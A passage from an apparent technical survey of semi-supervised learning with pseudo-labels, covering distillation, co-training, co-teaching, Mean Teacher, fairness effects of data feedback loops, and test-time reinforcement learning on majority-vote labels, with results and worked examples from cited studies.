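The student's own balanced training data did not prevent this, perhaps because matching a teacher's scores constrains a student more than matching labels does. A linear classifier with m inputs can separate a set of labelled points in many ways. But if it must match a linear teacher's exact scores on m + 1 suitably varied points, it must have the same weights as the teacher, so it gives the same scores on every input, including kinds it has never seen. Deep networks show a weaker version of this. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to give the same answer when an image's colours changed, then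 distilled it using images with no colour changes. The student gave the same answer for original and recoloured images 82% of the time, compared with 71% without the teacher.

A teacher's good properties may not transfer to students as easily as its bad ones. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied teachers trained to avoid shortcuts such as the background in Waterbirds. They tested eight of these debiasing methods, as well as ordinary training, on two image and two text datasets. They mainly measured the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on the worst group or on specially written hard examples.

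Students usually relied on shortcuts more than their larger teachers did. Much of that difference probably reflects their size, since small models trained without a teacher are also weaker. The difference between students and these small models, which isolates the effect of distillation, was much smaller. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary data but left accuracy on hard cases almost unchanged, so the gap between the two widened. Larger teachers did not reliably help, and one widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

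The team tried three remedies for the difference in shortcut reliance between teacher and student, which averaged 12.7 points with ordinary distillation. Starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 11.5, and distilling through a series of progressively smaller models reduced it to 9.9. Better training data, with balanced groups for images and filtered synthetic examples for text, reduced it most, to 8.2. This remedy did not change the distillation loss, but for image datasets it required knowing which group each image belonged to.

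### Using the teacher to predict the student's errors

All the methods so far train the student to imitate the teacher to some degree. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, drop imitation and train the teacher to predict the student's mistakes. Their method needs labelled examples from one population, called the source, and unlabelled examples from the target population, which may differ. It repeats four steps:

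1. Compute the student's error on each labelled source example. With squared loss, this is its prediction minus the true value.
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the unlabelled target examples.
4. Subtract a fraction η of each estimated error from the student's current prediction, and refit the student to the corrected values, with a penalty to keep it simple.

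A teacher whose estimates are always half the true value illustrates the advantage. If the true value is 10, the teacher predicts 5, and a student that imitates it will predict 5 however much data there is. Under the new method with η = 1, a student starting at 0 has an error of −10. The teacher estimates this error as −5, so the student moves to 5. The next estimate is −2.5, which moves the student to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but the student keeps improving until the estimated error is zero.

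Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of penalised regression. Their teacher has a fixed bias, and the source and target populations may differ. With suitable tuning, their student's error shrinks at the best rate any method could guarantee, while the error of a student that imitates the teacher stays above a fixed constant regardless of sample size. Experiments on artificial data and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, agreed with the theory.

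The method corrects only errors the teacher can detect. A teacher that underestimates a group's errors by half will still remove them eventually. A teacher that can't distinguish the group from the rest of the population will estimate an average error for everyone, and that average could be zero if the student errs in opposite directions on the group and on everyone else. The labelled source data must also include enough of the group for the teacher to detect its errors. Ordinary pseudo-labelling has no such correction, because it never compares the student's predictions with true labels or passes the difference back to the teacher.

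## Models that label data for each other

In self-training, a model trains on labels that include its own mistakes. If two models label data for each other, each model's mistakes go first to the other model, which may correct them. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, which may be true for one group but not for another.

### Co-training and its two views

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced the idea for data with two separate descriptions, or views, each of them enough in principle to identify the class. Their task was to find course home pages among 1,051 web pages from university computer science departments. One view was the words on the page, and the other was the words in links pointing to it. They trained one classifier on each view with 12 labelled pages, then repeated three steps 30 times:

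1. Both classifiers label a pool of 75 unlabelled pages.
2. Each one selects the page it most confidently calls a course page and the three it most confidently calls something else.
3. The selected pages join a shared labelled set, and both classifiers train on it again.

Together the two classifiers had an error of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained only on the 12 labelled pages. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The classifiers share one labelled set, so each also trains on examples it labelled itself. Blum and Mitchell did not test a single classifier training on its own labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having two.

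Their theorem assumes that the two views are independent given the class. Among course pages, for example, the words in a link must not help predict the words on the page. Suppose the link classifier misses 60% of course pages and wrongly flags 10% of other pages. Under independence, the course pages it misses contain the same mix of words as those it finds. Course pages still get the label "course" four times as often as other pages, so with enough unlabelled pages the page classifier can learn the difference. Besides independence, the theorem requires only that the two error rates add up to less than 100% and that the page classifier can learn from randomly corrupted labels. A self-trained classifier lacks this protection because the pages it misses share the words that made it miss them.

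Independence is a strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell considered it somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write the page and the links, but added that it is "not really so plausible after all", because their theorem shows that a learner would need almost no labels if independence held.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that, within each class, the errors in labels from one view must not depend on the other view. Differences between groups can also break this assumption. For example, if the link classifier misses 10% of English course pages but 60% of Spanish ones, the page classifier can learn that Spanish pages are not course pages, because it can tell the languages apart.

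### What agreement removes

A simple way to use two models is to keep only the pseudo-labels on which they agree. With two classes, and models that each have an error rate e and err independently, the share of agreed labels that are wrong is

$$\frac{e^2}{(1-e)^2+e^2}$$

Take a well-served group A and a badly served group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 20% | 40% |
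| Both models right | 64% | 36% |
| Both models wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Coverage (the models agree) | 68% | 52% |
| Wrong among agreed labels | 5.9% | 30.8% |
| Wrong among agreed labels if all errors are shared | 20% | 40% |

Agreement lowers both groups' error rates but raises the ratio between them from 2 to about 5 and widens the gap from 20 points to 25. This is because agreement squares the odds of a mistake (the ratio of wrong labels to right ones), which fall from 1/4 to 1/16 for group A but only from 2/3 to 4/9 for group B. Agreement has no effect on an error rate of 50% and raises higher ones, for example from 60% to 69%. Group B also loses a larger share of its examples. If it makes up 10% of the unlabelled pool, it supplies 7.8% of the agreed labels.

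When the models make all the same errors, they agree on everything and the filter removes nothing. Voting among one model's own answers carries the same risk. The worst case for fairness is when the models err independently on group A but identically on group B, perhaps because they all learned about B from the same few unrepresentative examples. The agreed labels are then 5.9% wrong for A and 40% wrong for B.

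Co-training can succeed without full independence. *CURL* (2015), a study of image classification, cites a result by Wang and Zhou that it can work when the two classifiers' disagreement rate exceeds their error rates. The independent models in the table meet this condition, disagreeing on 32% of group A and 48% of group B. If the second model instead copies the first on a random half of the examples and errs independently on the rest, disagreement falls to 16% and 24%, below the error rates, and 14% and 37% of the agreed labels are wrong. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) extends the theory to data with only one view. That case matters for photographs, where the two models usually see the same pixels and differ mainly in their random starting parameters.

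### Co-teaching and the low-loss rule

In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained two networks on a related problem, in which every example has a label but many labels are wrong. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains only on those. Both networks keep every example at first, then discard a growing share over ten epochs until that share equals the estimated share of wrong labels. The method relies on networks learning regular patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a low loss early in training suggests a correct label.

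They compared this with ordinary training and with MentorNet, a method in which one network selects low-loss examples for itself. The test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Wrong labels in the training set | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all naming one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

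Exchanging examples helped most when the wrong labels were consistent, which is encouraging for self-training because a model's mistakes often follow a pattern too. But the researchers fixed the wrong labels in advance, so neither network trained on labels produced by the other.

*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the two networks gradually reach a consensus, after which co-teaching is no better than one network selecting examples for itself. The paper's version first discards every example on which the networks agree, then exchanges low-loss examples from the remainder. This is the opposite of the agreement filter, and it needs labels supplied with the data to compute the loss. If two equally accurate models used pseudo-labels instead in a two-class problem, each would be wrong on half of the examples where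 they disagree.

The low-loss rule tends to discard correctly labelled examples from rare groups. If a network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the label is wrong or the example is just unfamiliar. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by cutting five of the ten classes in two image datasets to 1% of their size. Those five classes then made up about 1% of the training data, but only 0.04% to 0.17% of the labels that co-teaching selected. Adding a partner network helps little, because rare examples have a high loss in both networks.

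Tuning for average accuracy may make this worse. With 45% of the labels wrong on MNIST, Han, Yao and colleagues got 87.6% accuracy by discarding 45% of each batch and 97.9% by discarding 56%. The second setting must throw away some correct labels, and the ones it throws away are those with the highest loss. (At 68%, accuracy fell to 69.5%.)

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to average each example's loss over several epochs and subtract a bonus that is larger for examples the networks have rarely selected. This makes those examples more likely to be selected. If an example's label is correct, its loss should fall once a network trains on it. The method raised the rare classes' share of the selected labels to between 0.28% and 0.60%, still below their share of the data. With 10% noise on the reduced MNIST data, accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than with the competing methods.

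*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) offers another remedy, which is to compare losses only among examples with the same label. Like per-class confidence thresholds, this can help a rare class but doesn't target a demographic group. Selecting high-loss examples instead doesn't solve the problem either. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) examined a method that looks for minority-group examples among a model's mistakes. The method found them at every noise level, but as noise increased, mislabelled majority examples far outnumbered them. If a minority makes up 5% of the data and a fifth of the majority's labels are wrong, about four in five of the high-loss examples come from the majority.

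### Mean Teacher

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, get a second model almost for free by averaging the first one over time. After each training step t, the teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters θ:

$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

α is 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old parameters are poor, and 0.999 later. The student learns from the true labels and from a penalty on the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's, with different random noise applied to each model.

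Averaging improves the targets. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 46.4% when training used only labelled data, 27.4% when the student was its own teacher, and 21.6% with the averaged teacher. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding errors with 250 labels were 27.8%, 9.7% and 4.4%.

But the teacher is not an independent check on the student. If a parameter changes by a steady amount v per step, the formula puts the teacher about 99v behind when α is 0.99 and 999v behind when it is 0.999. As training settles, v shrinks towards zero and so does the distance between the models. *Dual Student* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the teacher converges to the same parameters as the student whenever the student converges. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the distance between the student and the averaged teacher approached zero, in both parameters and predictions,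 while two separately trained networks stayed further apart. A mistake that lasts long enough therefore ends up in both models, and training the student to match the teacher then reinforces it.

In Dual Student, Ke and colleagues replaced the teacher with a second student that has its own starting parameters. Making the two students match on every example worked poorly, because they passed wrong predictions to each other and accuracy fell late in training. Dual Student therefore lets one student learn from the other's prediction only if that prediction is stable, meaning that two altered copies of an image get the same class and at least one of them gets it with high confidence. If only one student's prediction is stable, the other learns from it. If both are stable, the student whose predictions for the two copies differ less guides the other.

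With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 18.8% for Mean Teacher, 17.4% for two students matched on every example and 15.7% for Dual Student. The gap between Mean Teacher and Dual Student was larger when the labelled and unlabelled data came from different sources. With labelled digits from USPS and unlabelled digits from MNIST, two handwriting datasets, Mean Teacher reached 80.4% accuracy on MNIST and Dual Student reached 91.5%. Adding more students helped little. On CIFAR-10, the error was 15.0% with four students and 14.8% with eight. Giving one student a larger and different architecture cut the error to 12.4%, though this may be due to the extra capacity as well as the different design.

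### Disagreement and shared errors in practice

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor*, measured how often co-trained networks give a pixel the same class. Two heads on one feature extractor agreed most, three separate networks agreed less, and two separate networks agreed least. Segmentation scores (average overlap between predicted and true regions) ran in the opposite order in nearly every setting:

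| Training | 331 labelled images | 662 labelled images | 1,323 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 61.2 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Two heads, shared features | 59.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Three networks | 65.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Two networks | 65.7 | 71.3 | 73.8 |

When the two heads shared features, they did worse than training without pseudo-labels in two of the three settings. Altering the images more heavily recovered most of the loss, raising the first score from 59.0 to 69.5, compared with 70.3 for two networks. Li and colleagues improved results further by giving the networks different architectures and inputs, such as ordinary pixels for one and the image's frequencies for the other.

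Li and colleagues also derive an error bound that falls as disagreement rises. If both networks start with an error bound b, have l labelled and u unlabelled examples, and disagree on a share d, the new bound is b + (u/l)(b − d), or zero if that is negative. More unlabelled data helps only if d exceeds b, which is much like Wang and Zhou's condition. The theorem's other requirements are strict. With 100 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled examples, b can't exceed about 3.5%, far below the error of most models that need help from unlabelled data. High disagreement also doesn't show that a method works, since a network that guesses at random often disagrees with other networks. They accept that the agreement rate alone can't rank methods.

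Recent work still follows the same principle. *Co-Training with Active Contrastive Learning and Meta-Pseudo-Labeling on 2D Projections* (2025) reports better test results when two networks exchange pseudo-labels than when one trains on its own. *Boosting Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation via Masked Image Consistency and Discrepancy Learning* (2025) adds a loss meant to keep its two models different. In a small contrary result, Biharie's bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Machine Learning Robustness to Sample Selection Bias* (2023), found that on artificial data whose labelled examples came mostly from one cluster per class, self-training improved accuracy more than co-training did. But its self-training method used several models to choose the labels, so the comparison was hardly a test of one model against two.

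No 2025 or 2026 study of co-training, co-teaching or Mean Teacher appears to report disagreement or shared errors by demographic group. The nearest evidence comes from ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared each ensemble of ten networks with its average member. The ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate at judging from a photograph whether someone was at least 40, but the gap between men and women was 2.2 points larger in the rate of positive predictions and 1.7 points larger in the true positive rate.

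When the networks predicted gender instead, the gap in true positive rates between age groups shrank by 0.7 points, and on chest X-rays no gap changed by more than 0.8 points. Gaps changed mainly where the individual networks already had large gaps, and the largest changes widened them. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to how much the networks' predictions differ from one another within each group, since averaging can cancel only the mistakes that the networks don't share. The networks in each ensemble trained independently, so the study doesn't show whether these gaps would grow further if the networks trained on each other's predictions.

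## Predictions that become the next training set

Self-training, distillation and co-training usually happen inside one project, whose engineers know which labels came from a model. Predictions can also enter another developer's training set unnoticed. For example, a company might release a classifier that tags photographs, and its users might publish the tagged photographs. If another company collects them from the web a few years later and mistakes the tags for human labels, it will train its new classifier on pseudo-labels. Once that classifier's tags reach the web, the next developer may do the same.

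Confirmation bias within one training run arises in much the same way, but in that case engineers can give pseudo-labels less weight, reject the uncertain ones or recompute them as the model improves. They can't do this when nobody knows that a label is a prediction. The loop also resembles repeated distillation, except that new data arrive in every round.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) formalised this process in *Data Feedback Loops*. The first model trains on human-labelled examples. In each later round, the training set gains m new examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the current model, and a new model trains on the result. They tracked a bias statistic, such as the gender balance of the model's predictions, across rounds.

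### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest label

How that statistic changes depends on how the model labels ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with nurses and doctors. In a version of their example with invented figures, a classifier labels people photographed in hospital uniforms as nurses or doctors. Among the women, 70% are nurses and 30% are doctors, and among the men the percentages are reversed. Apart from gender, nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two jobs.

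If the classifier always chooses the most likely label, it labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. This is the most accurate policy, and it is right 70% of the time. But the resulting labels include no female doctors or male nurses, so a model trained only on them has no examples of either. If there are as many women as men, half of all predictions are still "doctor", which matches the true total, but the gap between the shares of men and women labelled "doctor" has grown from 40 percentage points to 100.

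Sampling avoids this by drawing each label at random according to the classifier's predicted probabilities. A woman then gets the label "doctor" 30% of the time, and the next model can learn the same 70/30 split. Accuracy falls to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) because chance decides which women get which label, but 30% of the female doctors now get the correct label, whereas none did before. Storing the probabilities as soft labels would preserve the split without the random errors, but a published tag usually names just one class.

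Sampling also lets the split drift slightly. If each round trains only on 10,000 labels for women sampled in the round before, chance typically moves the share of doctors by about 0.46 percentage points per round. Nothing pulls the share back to 30%, so these steps add up to a typical drift of about 1.8 points after 16 rounds.

A classifier that always outputs its most likely class can still behave like a sampler over a whole dataset. Suppose a network has memorised every training label, including the 30% of women labelled "doctor". It may give a new photograph the label of the training photograph it most resembles, so that about 30% of new women are labelled "doctor". *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) connects this behaviour to "distributional generalization", the tendency of some models to reproduce the pattern of labels in their training data as well as the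 most common label. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments on image classification, role labelling and text generation, the models that behaved more like samplers were also more stable.

### A limit on the drift

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias can't grow without limit as long as human labels keep arriving:

$$\text{bias}\;\le\;\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Bias here is the difference between the statistic in the model's predictions and in the human labels. The calibration error δ is the largest gap in that statistic between any model's predictions in the loop and the data that model was trained on. If 30% of the women in a training set are doctors and the model predicts 28%, its calibration error is 2 points. This isn't the usual meaning of calibration, and the conference version of *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) uses "faithful" instead.

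The bound follows from a short calculation. Let B be the largest bias of any model in the loop. Predicted labels never make up more than k/(m + k) of the training set, and the human labels have no bias because they are the baseline. The training set's bias is therefore at most Bk/(m + k). Each model adds at most δ to the bias of its training set, so

$$B\le\frac{k}{m+k}\,B+\delta$$

and solving for B gives the bound. If human and predicted labels arrive in equal numbers, the bias can reach twice the calibration error. If only one new label in five is human, it can reach five times that error, and if no new human labels arrive, the bound disappears.

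### Small drift on CIFAR, large drift on imSitu

In the CIFAR experiment, dogs made up 50% of the data. Over repeated rounds, the share of dog predictions drifted by only 0.8 percentage points in one setting and 0.3 in another. Most dogs are recognisable in photographs, so the classifier seldom has to guess based on which class is more common. Accuracy rose while the bias grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. Both can rise together because every round also adds new human labels.

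The results were very different on imSitu, the collection of photographs of activities from which Zhao and colleagues took their cooking example. There the model predicts, among other things, the gender of the person doing the activity:

| | Human labels | First model | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female share | 70% | 90% | 97% or 95%, depending on the setting |
| Male share | 30% | 10% | 3% or 5% |

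Most of the distortion appeared before any predictions had entered the training set. The first model added 20 percentage points to the female share, and the next 16 rounds added another 7 or 5. But those later rounds cut the male share, which was 10% after the first model, by half or more.

The bound isn't useful here. The bias can't exceed 30 points, because the female share can't exceed 100%. The first model's calibration error is already 20 points, so the bound is 40 points if human and predicted labels arrive in equal numbers, and 30 even with two human labels for each predicted one. The theorem gives a meaningful limit only for models that reproduce their training data closely, as the CIFAR classifier did.

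An obvious remedy would be to sample the labels. The theory predicts that this would have kept the female share on imSitu near 70%, but Taori and Hashimoto tested explicit sampling only in text generation.

### Forty generations of classifiers

Wyllie and colleagues tracked accuracy and several group measures over many more generations, using four image datasets. Two contain digits, which they coloured red or green to create artificial groups and split into low and high to create two classes. One class stands for a favourable outcome, and images of one colour are more likely to belong to it. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether annotators called a face attractive, and the groups are men and women. In FairFace, it predicts gender, and the groups are defined by race and age.

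Their simplest experiment is a chain of classifiers:

1. An image generator and a labelling model train on the original data.
2. The generator produces images, the labelling model labels them, and the first classifier trains on them.
3. The same generator produces new images, and the first classifier labels them.
4. The second classifier trains on those images and labels, then labels images for the third, and so on.

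Only the labels pass through the loop, but all the images are artificial, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repeated labelling from the effect of poor images. On the digits, the loop itself clearly reduced accuracy, by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder digit dataset, it also increased the demographic parity and equalized odds differences by about 0.2 each.

The results for faces are less informative about the loop. On CelebA, the classifiers performed close to chance from the start, because the generator produced far too many faces of the "unattractive" class. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the equalized odds difference grew by 0.2. But the original labelling model, trained on real faces, was 88% accurate, so most of the drop to chance happened before any classifier trained on another's labels.

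These experiments also show how the damage can go unnoticed. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the equalized odds difference was close to zero. On the easier digits, this difference averaged less than 0.06 in every generation, but it came to more than 0.2 when measured against the original labels. A developer whose test set came from the same contaminated source as the training set would see only the small change from one generation to the next.

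### When the images degrade too

In a second set of experiments, each new generator also trained on images from the generator before it. Generators in such chains undergo model collapse, in which rare kinds of image disappear first and the output gradually converges on a few typical ones. The easier digits ended up looking like an 8, or like all ten digits laid on top of one another.

This second set of experiments produced the study's most dramatic result. Accuracy on CelebA fell by 15%, and men, the disadvantaged group, went from about 42% of the original training data to eventually 0% of the generated faces. Men were disadvantaged because annotators had called them attractive less often. A loop in which classifiers only relabel images can't eliminate a group like this, because it doesn't change who appears in the images. The result is therefore evidence about generators that train on their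 own output, and it would be wrong to cite it as an effect of pseudo-labelling.

The generated data became useless for training a classifier after about 15 generations on the easier digits, 5 on the harder ones and between 1 and 5 on the two sets of faces. Which group or class would dominate the generated data was hard to predict. On CelebA, the generators converged on women and on the "unattractive" class, although most women in the original data were labelled "attractive".

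In these chains, classifiers that took their labels from the previous classifier were 10 to 20 points more accurate on both digit datasets than classifiers that took them from the original labelling model. Wyllie and colleagues explain this as gradual adaptation, since each classifier adjusts to slightly degraded images, while the original labelling model was trained only on real ones. The inherited labels also produced much larger gaps between groups. The gaps were very small without them because those classifiers ended up giving everyone the favourable label, which made their predictions useless.

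### Reparative sampling

If every round of predictions changes the data, a developer could choose to change it in a fairer direction. Wyllie and colleagues take this idea from "algorithmic reparation", a proposal by Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) to use machine learning to redress past discrimination, if necessary by treating groups unequally. Their method, STAR, rebalances each training batch:

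1. Draw more images than the batch needs. The surplus is the "reparation budget", usually 25% of the batch size.
2. Predict each image's class with the previous classifier and its group with a separate model.
3. Fill equal quotas for every combination of group and class, as far as the images allow.
4. Fill any remaining places at random from the leftover images.

For a batch of 256 with two groups and two classes, the pool has 320 images and each combination of group and class has a quota of 64. In the original coloured digits, the two smaller combinations each make up 15% of the data, so a pool with those proportions would contain only 48 of each. All 48 enter the batch, raising each one's share to about 19%, and the 32 unfilled places go to the larger combinations. The correction from one batch is modest, but the classifier that trains on it should predict a more even mix, so the next pool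 will be closer to the quotas and self-reinforcement will favour the smaller groups.

In the chains with a fixed generator, STAR substantially reduced the demographic parity and equalized odds differences on both digit datasets and on CelebA, though it lowered accuracy on the harder digits. On the easier digits, demographic parity kept improving after generation 15, but the equalized odds and accuracy gaps began to grow. Hardt and colleagues described this conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, which arises here because the favourable class contains 70% of one colour group and 30% of the other.

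STAR did not make the predictions on FairFace fairer, even though the original dataset is almost evenly balanced by race. The generator produced too few faces of each non-white race to fill the quotas. The race classifier was about 80% accurate on white faces but only about 45% accurate on the others, so it also put many images in the wrong category.

When the generators were also trained in a chain, using STAR only for the classifiers gave no consistent benefit. Applying it to the generators' training data preserved the balance of groups and classes better, but reduced accuracy somewhat and did not stop the collapse. Rebalancing also reuses images from a small group more often, which leaves that group more exposed to any errors each generation adds. Wyllie and colleagues call STAR a simulation of reparation and do not claim that equal quotas are just.

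### A language model that trains on its own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found a growing gender gap in a related process, in which a model writes new training text instead of labelling existing examples. They first trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. In each later round, they gave the model the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the result. They tested the model by having it read a real biography and choose between the correct profession and a related one.

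After five rounds, the typical gap between men and women in how often the model chose the correct profession had grown from 13.2 to 19.4 points. For nurses, whose alternative was "physician", the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43, which is very close to the example from Taori and Hashimoto. But when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the overall gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and fell to 13.5 as accuracy declined. Results for single professions also varied widely between rounds. The gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12, so the figure for nurses may be partly noise.

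### What fresh human labels change

Human labels are the only part of the loop that doesn't depend on earlier predictions. In Taori and Hashimoto's bound, raising the human-labelled share of the new data from a fifth to a half cuts the multiplier from 5 to 2. But the multiplier can't fall below 1. Even purely human labels would not prevent the first model's jump from 70% to 90% on imSitu. That would require changing how the model learns or chooses its predictions.

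The bound also holds only if people produced the labels counted as human. Wyllie and colleagues cite evidence that some paid annotators now use language models. If half of the new labels are supposedly human but a quarter of those come from a model with the same bias, the multiplier rises from 2 to about 2.7. The bound doesn't count bias in the human labels either, so a stable loop can still preserve the annotators' mistakes.

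Experiments support the value of data from outside the loop. When Wyllie and colleagues replaced half of the generated images in the classifier chains with real ones, performance improved greatly, but it isn't clear whether the real images kept their human labels. In the paper's formula, the previous classifier labels them, but the discussion implies that adding real images reduced the role of predicted labels. If the previous classifier did label them, the improvement would come from better images.

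Real data can also change in response to a model. People whom a system serves badly may stop using it and so drop out of the data it collects. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by choosing the real images in proportion to the previous classifier's predictions for each group and class. New human labels for the people who remain would do little for those who have left, so a developer would have to seek out the people who left.

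The language model study included a control that trained repeatedly on the human-written biographies. Its gender gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the larger gaps. But the control's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42.1% to 34.6%. Training on biographies that the model had completed itself lowered the score not much further, to 32.1%. The control also reused the same biographies each time, so it doesn't show what effect new ones would have had.

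### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All three studies simulated the loop rather than following a deployed system and its successors. Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case because all the artificial data used to train each model come from the one immediately before it. Data from the web would mix the output of many models, including earlier ones whose errors had less time to accumulate.

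There is better evidence that predictions enter later training data in machine translation. Developers collect pairs of matching texts from the web, and some of those pairs contain machine translations. Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis were already working on detecting them in 2011, and Wyllie and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that removing such text improves later models. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google watermarked its own translations, which would allow it to recognise them later. Companies and researchers have thus treated the problem as real for years, but these examples don't measure how any group fared.

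In predictive policing, the model's predictions affect which offences are recorded. A model sends officers to a neighbourhood, they record more offences there because they are present, and those records train the next model. Wyllie and colleagues cite research in this field which found that patrols may converge on low-income, non-white communities. Later theoretical work concluded that careful weighting of the training data can moderate this feedback but not remove it. The loop can produce a disparity even if every recorded offence is labelled correctly, because the data omit offences in places where no officers were present to record them.

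To measure the effect in a real system, developers would need to know which labels came from a model, which model produced them, and what a person would have answered. Wyllie and colleagues suggest that developers borrow methods from archivists and keep detailed records of where their data came from. Developers would also need a test set that people labelled before the first model's release, because the experiments by Wyllie and colleagues show that a newer test set might reveal little of the effect.

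## Language models trained on their own answers

The language model that completed biographies trained on whole texts it had written, but language models can also train on their own solutions to problems with short, definite answers, such as maths problems. Many different solutions can end in the same answer, and agreement among them replaces a confidence score. This method, called test-time reinforcement learning, has produced large gains in accuracy, but it has also led some models to give the same answer to every question.

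### The vote as a pseudo-label

Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and makes them more likely. For maths problems, the reward usually depends on whether the answer matches a known solution. Zuo and colleagues replaced the known solution with a vote in 2025. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample G solutions to an unlabelled question from the current model, often 32 or 64.
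2. Take the commonest final answer as the pseudo-label. Researchers call this the majority answer, even if it has less than half the votes.
3. Give a reward of +1 to each solution that ends in this answer and −1 to the others.
4. Subtract the mean reward for the question and divide by the standard deviation. The result is each solution's advantage.
5. Update the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
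6. Repeat with the updated model.

The method needs no labels, so a model can train on the questions used to test it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the training and test questions are the same.

Step 4 has an awkward side effect. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a share f of the solutions agree with the vote, each of them has an advantage of

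$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This is 0.33 when 90% of the samples agree and 3 when only 10% do. Multiplying by f gives the combined push towards the winning answer, which is 0.3 in both cases. Training therefore pushes the model as hard towards an answer that wins with 10% of the samples as towards one that wins with 90%, whereas FixMatch would ignore the 10% answer as too uncertain. If all the samples agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the answer is wrong.

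### How often the majority is wrong

Suppose a question has K possible answers, and the model gives the right one more often than any other, by a margin d. If the G samples are independent, Vakada and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong majority})\le (K-1)\,e^{-Gd^2/2}$$

For K = 10 and d = 0.2, the bound is 2.5 at G = 64 samples, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at about 110 samples and reaches about 5% at 256. The actual risk can be much lower. If the model gives the right answer 28% of the time and each of nine wrong answers 8% of the time, a normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong majority at about 2% with 64 samples.

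These results require a positive margin. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the opposite case for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ½ − γ, the chance of a wrong majority among G samples is at least 1 − exp(−2Gγ²). For a model that is right 40% of the time, that is at least 73% with 65 samples and 99.4% with 257. A single sample would be wrong 60% of the time, so voting makes a wrong label more likely, and taking more samples increases the risk.

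Extra samples thus remove the error due to chance but not the error on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Those questions generally can't be identified from the model's own answers, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

### Gains from training on the vote

On many maths tests, the model's most common answer is right often enough for the method to work well. Vakada and colleagues trained only about 100,000 of the roughly 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.9% to 76.7%. Voting among the model's answers before training already gave 73.4%, so most of the gain came from teaching it to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting. Accuracy also rose from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other maths problems, which shows that the model had not just memorised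 the pseudo-labels.

True labels made no clear difference in this restricted set-up, where they gave an accuracy of 75.5%. They mattered more when all the parameters could change, with accuracy at 77.0% for pseudo-labels and 87.9% for true labels. The gap was smaller for a version of the model specialised in maths (83.8% and 85.1%), presumably because its majority answers were more often right.

### Collapse onto one answer

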